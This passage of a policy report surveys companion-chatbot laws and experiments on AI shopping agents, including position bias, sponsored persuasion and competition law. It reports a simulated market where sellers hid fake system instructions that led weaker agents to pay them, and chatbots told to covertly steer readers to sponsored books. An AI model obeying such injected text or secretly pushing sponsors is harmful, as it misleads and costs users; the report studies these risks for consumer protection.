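**California**'s companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and relies largely on notices and crisis procedures. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, give minors regular reminders and have procedures to prevent suicide, according to the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit material for minors. Adults are entitled to a notice only if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human.

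The law's most useful feature is that people harmed by a violation can sue for damages. But the duties Fraser and colleagues describe do not include a duty to avoid making users dependent. The girl's parents could sue if a missing reminder had injured her, but the law would not help them much if the company had sent every reminder.

**New York** already had a law of this kind, which requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The unemployed man who talks to his assistant for two hours a night would see only the first notice. Fraser and colleagues consider such notices worthwhile because they are cheap and may help some users, but insufficient because people can become strongly attached to a chatbot while fully aware of what it is.

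New York went much further in October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18. These include simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided earlier (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when a child abandons them. De Freitas and colleagues found similar guilt-inducing replies when they said goodbye to companion apps, so the legislators are responding to something companies really do.

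A list is easier to apply than the Commission's test. "I missed you" is a simulated emotion, and nobody has to predict whether the girl will become dependent. But a list can ban harmless behaviour and miss manipulative features invented later. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) asks where ordinary encouragement becomes prohibited flattery. Most parents would tell a child that her mediocre poem is wonderful, which is flattery, strictly speaking. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of $25,000, so companies have about two months from its signing to work out what counts as flattery.

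**Other American states** have mostly combined these approaches. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws twelve states had passed by September, before New York added its second. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to have procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Ten add stronger protection for minors, which generally includes reasonable measures against sexual content, features that maximise engagement, and emotional manipulation or dependency. Several also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

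Tobey and colleagues give discouraging a user from seeking help from adults as an example of manipulation. The girl's companion would clearly be doing this if it told her not to talk to her mother. Its polite invitation to come back whenever she feels misunderstood has a similar effect, but a court might well see nothing wrong with it.

Connecticut's law forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if the companies could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This test is hard to meet because a determined teenager can get most chatbots to produce most things. California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill with a similar test, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could amount to a total ban on minors using these chatbots.

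A law's definition of a companion matters as much as the duties it imposes. Fraser and colleagues compare two similarly worded exclusions. California's law excludes systems "used only for" purposes such as productivity, so it appears to cover ChatGPT, which people use for other things too. New York's earlier law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, so it may not cover ChatGPT. A company has some control over how it markets a product but very little over how people use it, so California's wording is better.

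**China**'s rules protect adults as well as children and explicitly address dependence. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required them to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, to intervene when they found signs of addiction, and to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Under the draft, minors needed a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship.

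A ban on design goals is easy to evade, because few companies write in a planning document that they want to make users dependent. The duty to look for dependence is more demanding, and is the part that might have helped the man with the CV. It also requires companies to keep judging how their users feel, which is uncomfortable anywhere, and more so in a country where the state has wide access to company data.

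**Australia** mainly regulates content. Its code for online services carries penalties of up to A$49.9 million and requires age checks where a chatbot has a high risk of producing material such as instructions for violence. A companion that never produces such material could still tell the girl every day that it missed her. Fraser and colleagues think the code needs more measures against harmful relationships.

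| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who is protected | What it bans or requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal | Everyone not shown to be over 18 | Bans simulated relationships likely to create dependence; limits memory; requires risk checks | Authorities under the AI Act |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Adults and children | As drafted, bans dependence as a design goal and requires providers to look for it | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
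| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Mainly minors, with some duties to adults | Requires notices and suicide procedures; restricts sexual content for minors | People harmed by a violation, through lawsuits |
| New York S9051B | Signed; in force from January 2027 | Under-18s | Restricts twelve features, including simulated emotion and flattery | The state, with penalties of $25,000 |
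| UK ban on "romantic companions" | Announced | Under-18s | Would bar them from chatbots that simulate sexual relationships and restrict similar "intimate" features | Not yet settled |

### What the UK has done

The UK has no law aimed at emotional dependence. It has only the Online Safety Act, which has gaps, and the powers ministers gained in April 2026. In June the government said it would keep under-18s away from "romantic companion" chatbots and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots, but it has not defined an intimate functionality.

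McStay (2026) argues in *Intimate Functionality* that the government has misjudged the problem by concentrating on romance. McStay and a colleague surveyed 1,009 British users of AI companions aged 13 to 18. The most common reason for using one was to get advice, while romance and sex came last at about 5%. More than three quarters of them used ChatGPT for this. Just over half had confided something serious to an AI at least once, and 7% were withdrawing into these relationships. A rule about sexual role-play would not help lonely teenagers, who are much more typical users than those with virtual boyfriends.

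McStay would prefer to regulate "emulated empathy", technology built to look as though it cares. He chaired the group that wrote a technical standard on the subject for the engineering association IEEE, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Some of the standard's 29 recommendations are practical, such as watching for early signs of dependence and directing distressed users to human help. But McStay says that emulated empathy is present in every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm, so legislators who adopted the term would still have to decide how much warmth to allow.

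The government's most recent step does not address dependence either. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from DCMS, the department responsible for digital policy, opens a seven-week consultation on making more chatbots protect people from illegal content, but it is not illegal for a chatbot to tell a child that it missed her.

### Age checks, free speech and lost support

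The KIDS Act and New York's new law both treat users as children until a company establishes that they are adults. Adults who want the restricted features may therefore have to prove their age. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank in Washington, Ambrose (2026) considers age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media laws. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards. Age checks raise particular privacy concerns for companion chatbots, because they could link a user's passport to conversations about their marriage. Companies can avoid the checks by removing the restricted features for everyone. Many adults would not miss being told that a chatbot was sad without them, but others would lose a feature they value through no fault of their own.

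Parental controls also have weaknesses. In a survey of French families reported in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to help their children with AI.

This matters because the KIDS Act relies on parents most for the youngest children. It would generally stop under-13s from having social media accounts, but would let them use AI companions through parental tools. The European Parliament had asked for a minimum age of 16 for companions as well, or 13 with parental consent, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. Galissaire accepts that the difference may be justified but wants evidence for it. In the French survey, half of the regular users of AI companions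 reported negative emotions at least weekly, against 38% of all the teenagers, but she notes that unhappy teenagers may simply be more likely to use companions.

Ambrose also worries that strict laws would cut children off from tools that help them. Some lonely children do find comfort in a chatbot, and a 15-year-old who is afraid to tell his parents that he is gay may have nobody else to ask. But most of these laws would let him keep asking. They restrict simulated affection much more than advice, and Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots did no more for adults' emotional health over a month than cold ones. If children are similar, they would lose little when a chatbot stopped claiming to miss them. (Connecticut's law could have a higher cost, if companies responded by withdrawing their chatbots from minors.)

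Children who are already attached pose a separate problem. Fraser and colleagues recommend introducing restrictions gradually and with adequate notice, and they criticise companies for making major changes abruptly. A month's warning and a suggestion of someone else to talk to would not much comfort the girl in the example on the day her companion became formal with her, but they would be better than nothing.

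Free speech is the most serious legal objection to these laws in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, because it restricted protected expression and the evidence of harm was too weak. A chatbot company could argue that New York's limits on flattery and personal opinions also restrict protected expression. The state could reply that it is regulating a product's design, not ideas, the distinction Judge Conway drew in the Character.AI case. California's required notices are easier to defend because companies only have to state a fact. American courts are therefore most likely to strike down the laws that do the most about dependence.

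### Adults

Most of these laws do little to protect adults, although many adults use chatbots in the same way. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use them too, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. The UK has several times as many adults as children, so most users are adults.

There is a respectable reason to treat adults differently. They are allowed to make choices that are bad for them, and it would be worrying for a government to decide which friendships are healthy. But adults' freedom to choose does not justify designs that make it harder to choose. A ban on making users feel guilty when they say goodbye would leave the man with the CV free to talk to his companion all night, and would help him stop when he wanted to.

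A report for the European consumer organisation BEUC, which included practical tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's chatbot, concludes that the EU's laws on AI, data protection and unfair commercial practices are promising but limited in practice against designs that cause dependence. According to BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), part of the difficulty with the AI Act's ban on manipulation is that it is unclear which practices the ban covers.

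Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care, which would require companies to look after their users' interests without listing every risk in advance. The duty would cover adults and apply to new features. But it would bring back the uncertainty about the standard of care that the student with the wellbeing app faced in England. Combining detailed rules for the worst designs with a general duty would probably work better than either alone.

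Some companies have gone further than the law requires. OpenAI now treats emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a sign that the chatbot should respond differently, for adults as well as children. Fraser and colleagues consider this approach more advanced than the American statutes in dealing with unhealthy relationships. But users cannot enforce it, outsiders cannot easily check it, and OpenAI can drop it at any time. The EU's forthcoming Digital Fairness Act may give adults firmer protection, since Galissaire expects it to address many of the same design practices as the KIDS Act.

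## Experiments on how AI shopping agents choose products

Even an assistant with no warmth can cost its user money. The woman who ended up with the £23 kettle cannot tell why her assistant passed over an equally good one for £20. It may favour whatever comes first on the page, a bias that nobody intended. The seller may have worded the listing to get AI agents to choose it. Or the company behind the assistant may have instructed it to favour sellers who pay commission, which is deliberate preferencing. She loses £3 in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A more capable model might not have the bias, but it would also be better at following an instruction to favour certain sellers.

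Researchers can separate these causes by building a simulated shop and changing one thing at a time. Real agents already make similar purchases. Amazon's *Buy for Me*, for example, orders products from other companies' websites once the customer confirms the details (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*).

### A shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked AI agents to buy things like toothpaste or an office lamp for a typical person from a page of eight products. Between runs, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, star ratings and numbers of reviews, as well as which products carried three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a warning that only a few items were left. Because the changes were random, if agents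 chose a product more often when it was in the top row, its position was the cause. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

The agents sensibly preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, and they reacted to price about as strongly as human shoppers do in other research. But they seem to have reacted too strongly to ratings. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, an extra tenth of a star raised that chance to between 15% and 20%.

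The shop's endorsement, "Overall Pick", had an even larger effect. The researchers estimated that it multiplied the odds of Claude Sonnet 4 picking a product by 2.9, which turns a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) into 24%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 10% chance became 43%. The "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a 10% chance, to 8% or 9% depending on the model.

Position also mattered a lot, although it has nothing to do with a kettle's quality. With Claude Sonnet 4, a £20 kettle in the second row would have sold no better than the same kettle at about £42.50 in the top row. That figure is partly an extrapolation, since the experiment mostly changed prices by a third or less. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the equivalent price was about £23.40, so position alone could explain the woman's £3 loss.

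These figures also suggest that paying for a good position would still work on agents. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller would have to cut the price by 8% to make up for the "Sponsored" label, but a place in the top row is worth far more than an 8% price cut. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the label's penalty nearly cancels out the benefit of the top row.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritise price made them far more sensitive to it and nearly eliminated the advantage of "Overall Pick", but some position bias remained. The agents favoured certain positions even when they received the products as a plain text list, so page layout was not the only cause.

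Preferring the top row may be reasonable in a real shop, where popular products often come first. The experiment shuffled the products on the page, which made this preference useless. Allouah and colleagues also did not test people the same way, so their results cannot show whether agents choose worse than the people they shop for.

While the research was under way, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished one. The researchers gave both versions the same products at the same prices. The most popular brand changed for both office lamps and toilet paper, and the Fitbit Versa, a smartwatch, lost about 25 percentage points of market share. The preview version had slightly avoided products in the top row, while the finished version favoured them.

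A manufacturer could therefore suddenly lose a large part of the sales it makes through agents without changing anything, and it would lose more if many shoppers relied on the same model. This is hard to call preferencing, because nothing suggests that Google wanted to sell fewer smartwatches. But because the products stayed the same, the shift in choices suggests that many of them had little to do with the products' merits.

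### Taking the first offer

Real purchases often involve asking several businesses for a price. Microsoft researchers simulated this in a market where some AI agents represented customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid.

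The researchers measured the customer's gain from each purchase as the value of getting everything they had asked for minus the price. They set that value at twice the average price of the order. For example, if a plate of flautas costs $11 on average and Alice wants one at a restaurant with live music, getting both is worth $22 to her. If her agent finds both for $10, she gains $12. If the restaurant turns out to have no live music, the purchase is worth nothing to her and she loses the $10.

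All the models accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

Taking the first of several equally good offers does not harm the customer, so this result does not by itself show a loss. Another experiment gives better evidence of one: when the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers did worse with every model. Their total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them. But they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably made it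 shop worse than it could have.

When the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses to start with, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The leading models also chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the search results. This is hard to reconcile with the strong position effects in the eight-product shop.

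### What changed with newer models

Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old. A later poster by Allouah and colleagues covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. A product's position still affected its sales, in ways that differed between models. The "Sponsored" label still reduced sales, and the shop's endorsement still raised them. Allouah and colleagues do not say whether these effects had become smaller.

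Wadi and Ma (2026) report more encouraging results from 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, which they compared with data on real shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did, and a product's position had less influence on whether they looked at it. Unlike people, they were most likely to skip products in the middle of the list. Position affected the final choice mainly when the model ran at low reasoning effort, meaning that it did less step-by-step thinking before answering. Since reasoning costs money, a free assistant may be more biased than a paid one built on the same model.

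Other evidence also suggests that people may be more prone to position bias than agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), a study of how agents influence one another, found little position bias in most models when each chose independently from a randomly ordered list. Humans given the same task showed more.

Nobody seems to have repeated Microsoft's test of first offers with the newest models. But newer models differ widely in a related weakness, confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits an existing view. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found a large effect in two versions of GPT-5.6 and no detectable effect in Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. An agent with a strong confirmation bias might look for reasons to accept the first offer it received, so the tendency to accept first offers could also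 vary by model.

Training may make agents less likely to settle early. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an AI agent selling to one of three buyers. Before training, it fixed on the buyer who opened at $10.50, slightly above the others, and never discovered that another had a budget of $40.11. After training, it tried the full list price on all three before settling on one. Similar training could presumably teach a buying agent to collect three quotes.

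Models also favour certain brands. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models with different kinds of user and different wordings of each question. In at least half of the topics, each of the three put its favourite brand in its top five recommendations more than 80% of the time. This consistency may be a bias inherited from training data, or the brand may be good, just as a human expert might recommend the same reliable washing machine to everyone.

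### Sellers who write for agents

Sellers can exploit these habits without the assistant company's help. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the description of one product in each category, using only its true features, and then reran the sales. The new descriptions made no significant difference in three quarters of the tests but produced large gains in the rest. A desk mat's share of purchases by GPT-4.1 rose by 22 percentage points after the new title put "Large" and "PU Leather" near the front. The same title raised its share by only 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no clear effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller would therefore have to know which models its customers use, and start again when those models are updated.

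Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase one added sentence in a product description could offset. They showed a model two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a sentence to one of the descriptions. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If that happened at a price 10% above its rival's, the sentence was worth 10% of the price.

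This method shows differences that a simple count of sales would not. At equal prices, six of the added sentences each won at least 95% of the time. But their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones.

Some of these sentences contain useful information, if they are true. A product that 10,000 people have bought may well be better than one that nobody has, so it is reasonable for an agent to consider this. But one of the most valuable changes added no information. The models paid a large premium for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over headphones that 1 in 10 buyers returns. The experiment included some old models, such as GPT-4o, so the exact amounts may not apply to current agents.

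Sellers can also influence the articles that agents read. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested 19 techniques that product-comparison articles use to influence human readers, such as framing one product more favourably than another. The techniques affected the rankings of all seven models, including GPT-5.4. The woman's assistant might therefore ignore the kettle maker's own advertising but still be swayed by the same message on a review site.

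Outright deception is less effective against more capable models. In the Microsoft market, some businesses invented awards, made up reviews or spread rumours of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others hid fake system instructions in their descriptions that told agents to choose their business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to fool, and the hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

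There is good evidence that sellers could gain by tailoring their pages to agents, but these experiments do not show how many sellers do so. Guo and colleagues cite a report that retailers are already changing their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations. Many of these changes may be harmless, because a clearer product title helps people too.

### Chatbots told to favour a sponsor

Deliberate preferencing is the easiest of these distortions to produce, because a company only has to add an instruction that users never see. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Selling labelled advertisements is very different from secretly instructing a chatbot to push certain products, but it gives a company a financial reason to care which products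 its users choose.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well such an instruction works. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books that came up to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

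| How the sponsored books appeared | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

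The detection score is the average share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot said they noticed any bias, compared with 15% of those who talked to the secretive one. Most of the people who noticed the open persuasion could also name the sponsored books.

Position hardly affected these readers' choices, but the instruction to persuade led about a third of them to choose a sponsored book when they otherwise would not have. Warnings and labels barely reduced this effect. The researchers guess that people may have seen the word "Sponsored" but not connected it with the friendly advice they were reading.

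The chatbots rarely lied. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and added caveats about the others. Conversations in which they criticized or neglected the other books in this way were the most likely to end with a sponsored book being chosen. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose when to use each technique. If it reflects cause and effect, a rule against false claims would miss much of the influence, because a chatbot can play down a book without saying anything false.

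It is less clear that the readers lost anything. Everyone could swap their book for $1, and people persuaded by a chatbot kept theirs about as often as people who had used the search page. When the researchers revealed what had happened, only about 5% more of the persuaded readers gave up their book. Every book had come up in response to the reader's own request, so the sponsored ones were probably reasonable choices. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns against treating the product a model selects as a measure of the buyer's benefit, and this experiment is a good example of why. Whether or not readers were worse off, writers whose books had no sponsor would have lost sales.

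The loss is easier to see when the sponsored product costs more. *Just Ask for a Table* set out to reproduce an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who nudged 23 models to recommend sponsored flights that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, most of the models did so. It had no human customers, so it shows only that the models would follow such an instruction. The e-book trial shows that people would often follow the models' recommendations. Nobody has yet tested how many people would spend their own money on a flight at double the price when a model recommends it.

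Users can defend themselves by adding a short request to their question. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four such requests. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. Asking for a table probably helps because it puts the two prices side by side. But users have to think of asking, and few people in the e-book trial suspected anything. The defence also doesn't help someone who has told an agent to book a flight and only wants to know when it leaves.

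Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked leading models to recommend products in 161 categories. For AI coding tools, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tended to favour their own developer's product (Claude Code and Codex, respectively), though some GPT models recommended Claude.

This looks like self-preferencing, but nobody outside the companies knows the cause. A company might have trained its model to promote its products, or it might have trained the model on a lot of its own documentation and unintentionally produced the same recommendations. An investigator could not tell which from the recommendations alone and would need the company's instructions to the model and its training records. The experiments show that deliberate preferencing works very well, but they are not evidence that any particular company is secretly doing it.

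### How accurate advice can leave a buyer worse off

Some buyers may lose money even if an assistant has no bias, no seller fools it and no sponsor pays for it. Guo and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in which a shop sells two of three products that differ in quality. A seller elsewhere has the third, which shoppers do not find on their own.

The model includes two kinds of AI, both of which know exactly what the buyer wants. An assistant picks the two of the three products that best suit the buyer and lets the buyer choose between them. An agent picks the best product itself and asks only for approval. When the buyers compare two products, they make the common human mistake of paying too much attention to price or quality, whichever differs more in percentage terms.

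Suppose a man is buying a coffee machine. The prices below are invented to illustrate how he chooses and are not the model's predictions.

| Machine | Worth to him | Price before the assistant | Price with the assistant | What he would gain with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £50 | £45 | £55 |
| B | £70 | Not in the shop | £24 | £46 |
| C | £30 | £10 | £8 | £22 |

Before he has the assistant, he compares A with C. A costs five times as much but is worth only about three times as much to him, so the price difference draws his attention. Suppose this makes him count only 60% of any difference in quality. A is worth £70 more to him than C, but he counts this as £42. That is still more than the extra £40 A costs, so he buys A and gains £50.

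The assistant then correctly shortlists A and B. The price stands out again, because A costs nearly twice as much as B but is worth less than one and a half times as much. A is worth £30 more to him than B, but the difference now feels like £18, which is less than the extra £21 A costs. He therefore buys B and gains £46, £4 less than before, even though A was on his shortlist and had become £5 cheaper. An agent buying at the same prices would have chosen A and gained him £55.

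Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. When the shop sells A and C, as here, buyers as a group still gain from the assistant, because prices fall and some people discover B. This held in every case the researchers could solve. The man is in the minority who would have been better off without it.

If prices are fixed, people should let an agent choose. But sellers can change their prices once they know how customers choose. When people give too little weight to quality, the maker of A finds it hard to charge much for it. An agent gives quality its full weight, so the maker may be able to charge more, and in some cases buyers as a group end up worse off than with no AI.

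An assistant can raise prices too, for a different reason. Suppose the shop sells A and B, and the assistant introduces people to the cheap machine C. The maker of B could cut its price to compete, but it charges everyone the same, so it would also earn less from customers who would pay more. It may prefer to give up the thriftiest buyers and keep its price high. The maker of A then faces less price competition from B and can raise its own price.

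The model assumes that the AI knows each buyer's tastes perfectly and ignores the shop's commission, both of which favour the AI. It also assumes that nothing distorts the buyer's judgement when an agent asks for approval. Nobody has tested its predictions on real shoppers, so it shows that such losses are possible but not how common they are. It also shows that an obvious way of checking these systems can miss such losses. An auditor who tested only whether the assistant ranked the coffee machines correctly would find no fault, and would have to look at what people bought, and at what price, to notice the man's £4.

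## Competition and consumer law when an assistant steers purchases

Losses like the man's £4 are hard to prove, but some laws do not require that proof. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for self-preferencing in its search engine, which broke the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The Commission did not work out what any shopper had lost. It fined Google another €430 million on the same day over its app store, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rule on self-preferencing currently covers few AI assistants and only some kinds of preferencing. If it covered every assistant, a regulator could act against preferencing even though the woman with the £23 kettle never noticed her loss.

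### What the Commission had to show about Google

The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services and products above similar ones from other companies. It also requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

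According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, the Commission turned this into a three-part test. The test is met when Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and displays it in the results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own service better. For example, someone who searches for a hotel sees a Google unit with a map, prices and filters, while a rival comparison site gets nothing as prominent. People can use the unit to compare offers and start a booking, so the Commission treated it as a separate service. It reached the same conclusion about eight others, including flights, translation and a solitaire game that Google had programmed itself.

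Google objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rivals, suppliers or users, and the Commission replied that it did not need any. Under the DMA, the Commission must base fines on the gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach, and the gatekeeper must demonstrate that it complies.

Ordinary competition law requires the Commission to prove much more. The Commission opened its first investigation into Google's search results in November 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and won the last appeal in September 2024. *Explaining self-preferencing* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the EU's highest court did not forbid dominant companies to favour their own services in general. The Commission had to show, among other things, market power and significant effects on competitors. Under the DMA, the Commission took 28 months from opening the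 case to imposing the fine.

The fine was small, at about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, when the maximum was 10%. The order to stop matters more. Google had 60 days to give similar services the same prominence as its own or stop giving its own prominence, and it risks daily penalties if it does neither. The Commission acknowledged that Google was already testing changes and called this substantial progress.

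A rule that requires no proof of harm is quick to enforce, but it can forbid things people like. Some travellers presumably prefer the map, and the decision does not address whether anyone who used it paid too much.

### Assistants that the rule may not reach

An assistant may name just one kettle where a search engine would show a list. The DMA still treats this as ranking that kettle above all the others, because its definition of ranking applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated". The single answer mainly makes the case harder to prove, because no other results are shown for comparison.

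A bigger obstacle is that the rule applies only to certain services. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by Hausfeld, a law firm that often represents claimants in competition cases, describes two ways an AI product can come under the DMA. A gatekeeper may build AI into a service that the Commission has already designated, or the AI company may itself offer a type of service on the DMA's list and be large enough to become a gatekeeper.

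Google has done the first with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, and AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot. But the July decision covers neither, and the Commission is still discussing with Google how its principles should apply. PPC Land also mentions a Frankfurt court that interpreted the concept of a separate product narrowly in a case about AI Overviews. If a court treats a written answer as another search result, Google has no separate service to favour, and the first part of the test is not met.

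That argument might fail if an assistant chooses only from a pre-selected group of suppliers. The Commission held that a unit is not search output if Google fills it this way instead of searching the web in general. Shopping assistants may well work like this. For instance, a protocol that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe requires merchants to apply to join and to submit their catalogues. If Google's assistant sold kettles only from merchants who had signed up, the Commission could argue that Google was running a shopping service.

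Even then, the ban on self-preferencing would not help the woman, because the assistant's company favoured a kettle from an independent seller that paid it commission, not a product of its own. A gatekeeper that did this might still break the broader duty to rank on fair and non-discriminatory terms, but the Google decision concerns Google's own services and does not settle how that duty applies to commission.

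The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI is not yet one of them, so the rules for gatekeepers do not apply to it. ChatGPT could put an OpenAI shopping service first in every answer without breaking Article 6(5).

That could change without a new law. The DMA's list includes "virtual assistants", which it defines as software that handles questions or tasks and gives access to other services in response. The definition dates from the time of voice assistants such as Siri, but it fits a shopping agent fairly well. The European Commission's *DMA Review* says the Commission will assess whether certain AI services belong in this category. *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported in June that large technology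 companies were giving the Commission figures on how many people use their assistants.

The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. ChatGPT easily passes the first threshold, since OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users for its search function alone (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The number of business users will grow as OpenAI signs up merchants and advertisers, so selling more through ChatGPT makes OpenAI more likely to become a gatekeeper.

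On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI must now assess the risks its service creates, submit to independent audits and give outside researchers access to data. These duties do not forbid preferencing, but they may help others detect it. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT "that retrieves, not the part that talks". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The distinction is artificial for a shopper, because the same reply may include search results and the assistant's opinion of them.

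### What the French competition authority found

Six days before the Google fine, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an advisory opinion on AI agents, in which it accused nobody of breaking the law. The most quoted figure in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market in May 2026.

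This figure shows which companies have the users but does not show which companies control shopping. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, a summary of the opinion, agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France. Less than 5% of traffic to online shops came from AI agents, though the authority thinks this could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. The authority is worried about where the market is heading. Building an agent is fairly cheap because a newcomer can rent a model, but finding users is expensive for a company that does not already own a phone operating system, browser or messaging app.

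The authority fears that shops will come to depend on a few agents for their customers. The company behind an agent could then favour its own services, discriminate between shops or make them accept its conditions in exchange for visibility. Advertising and partnerships could also influence the agent's answers. Shops that sell through an agent would no longer see what customers looked at before they bought. Users could find it hard to leave, because a new agent would not have their history. Some of the companies and organisations the authority consulted also mentioned collusion, which could arise if agents began to negotiate prices with one another.

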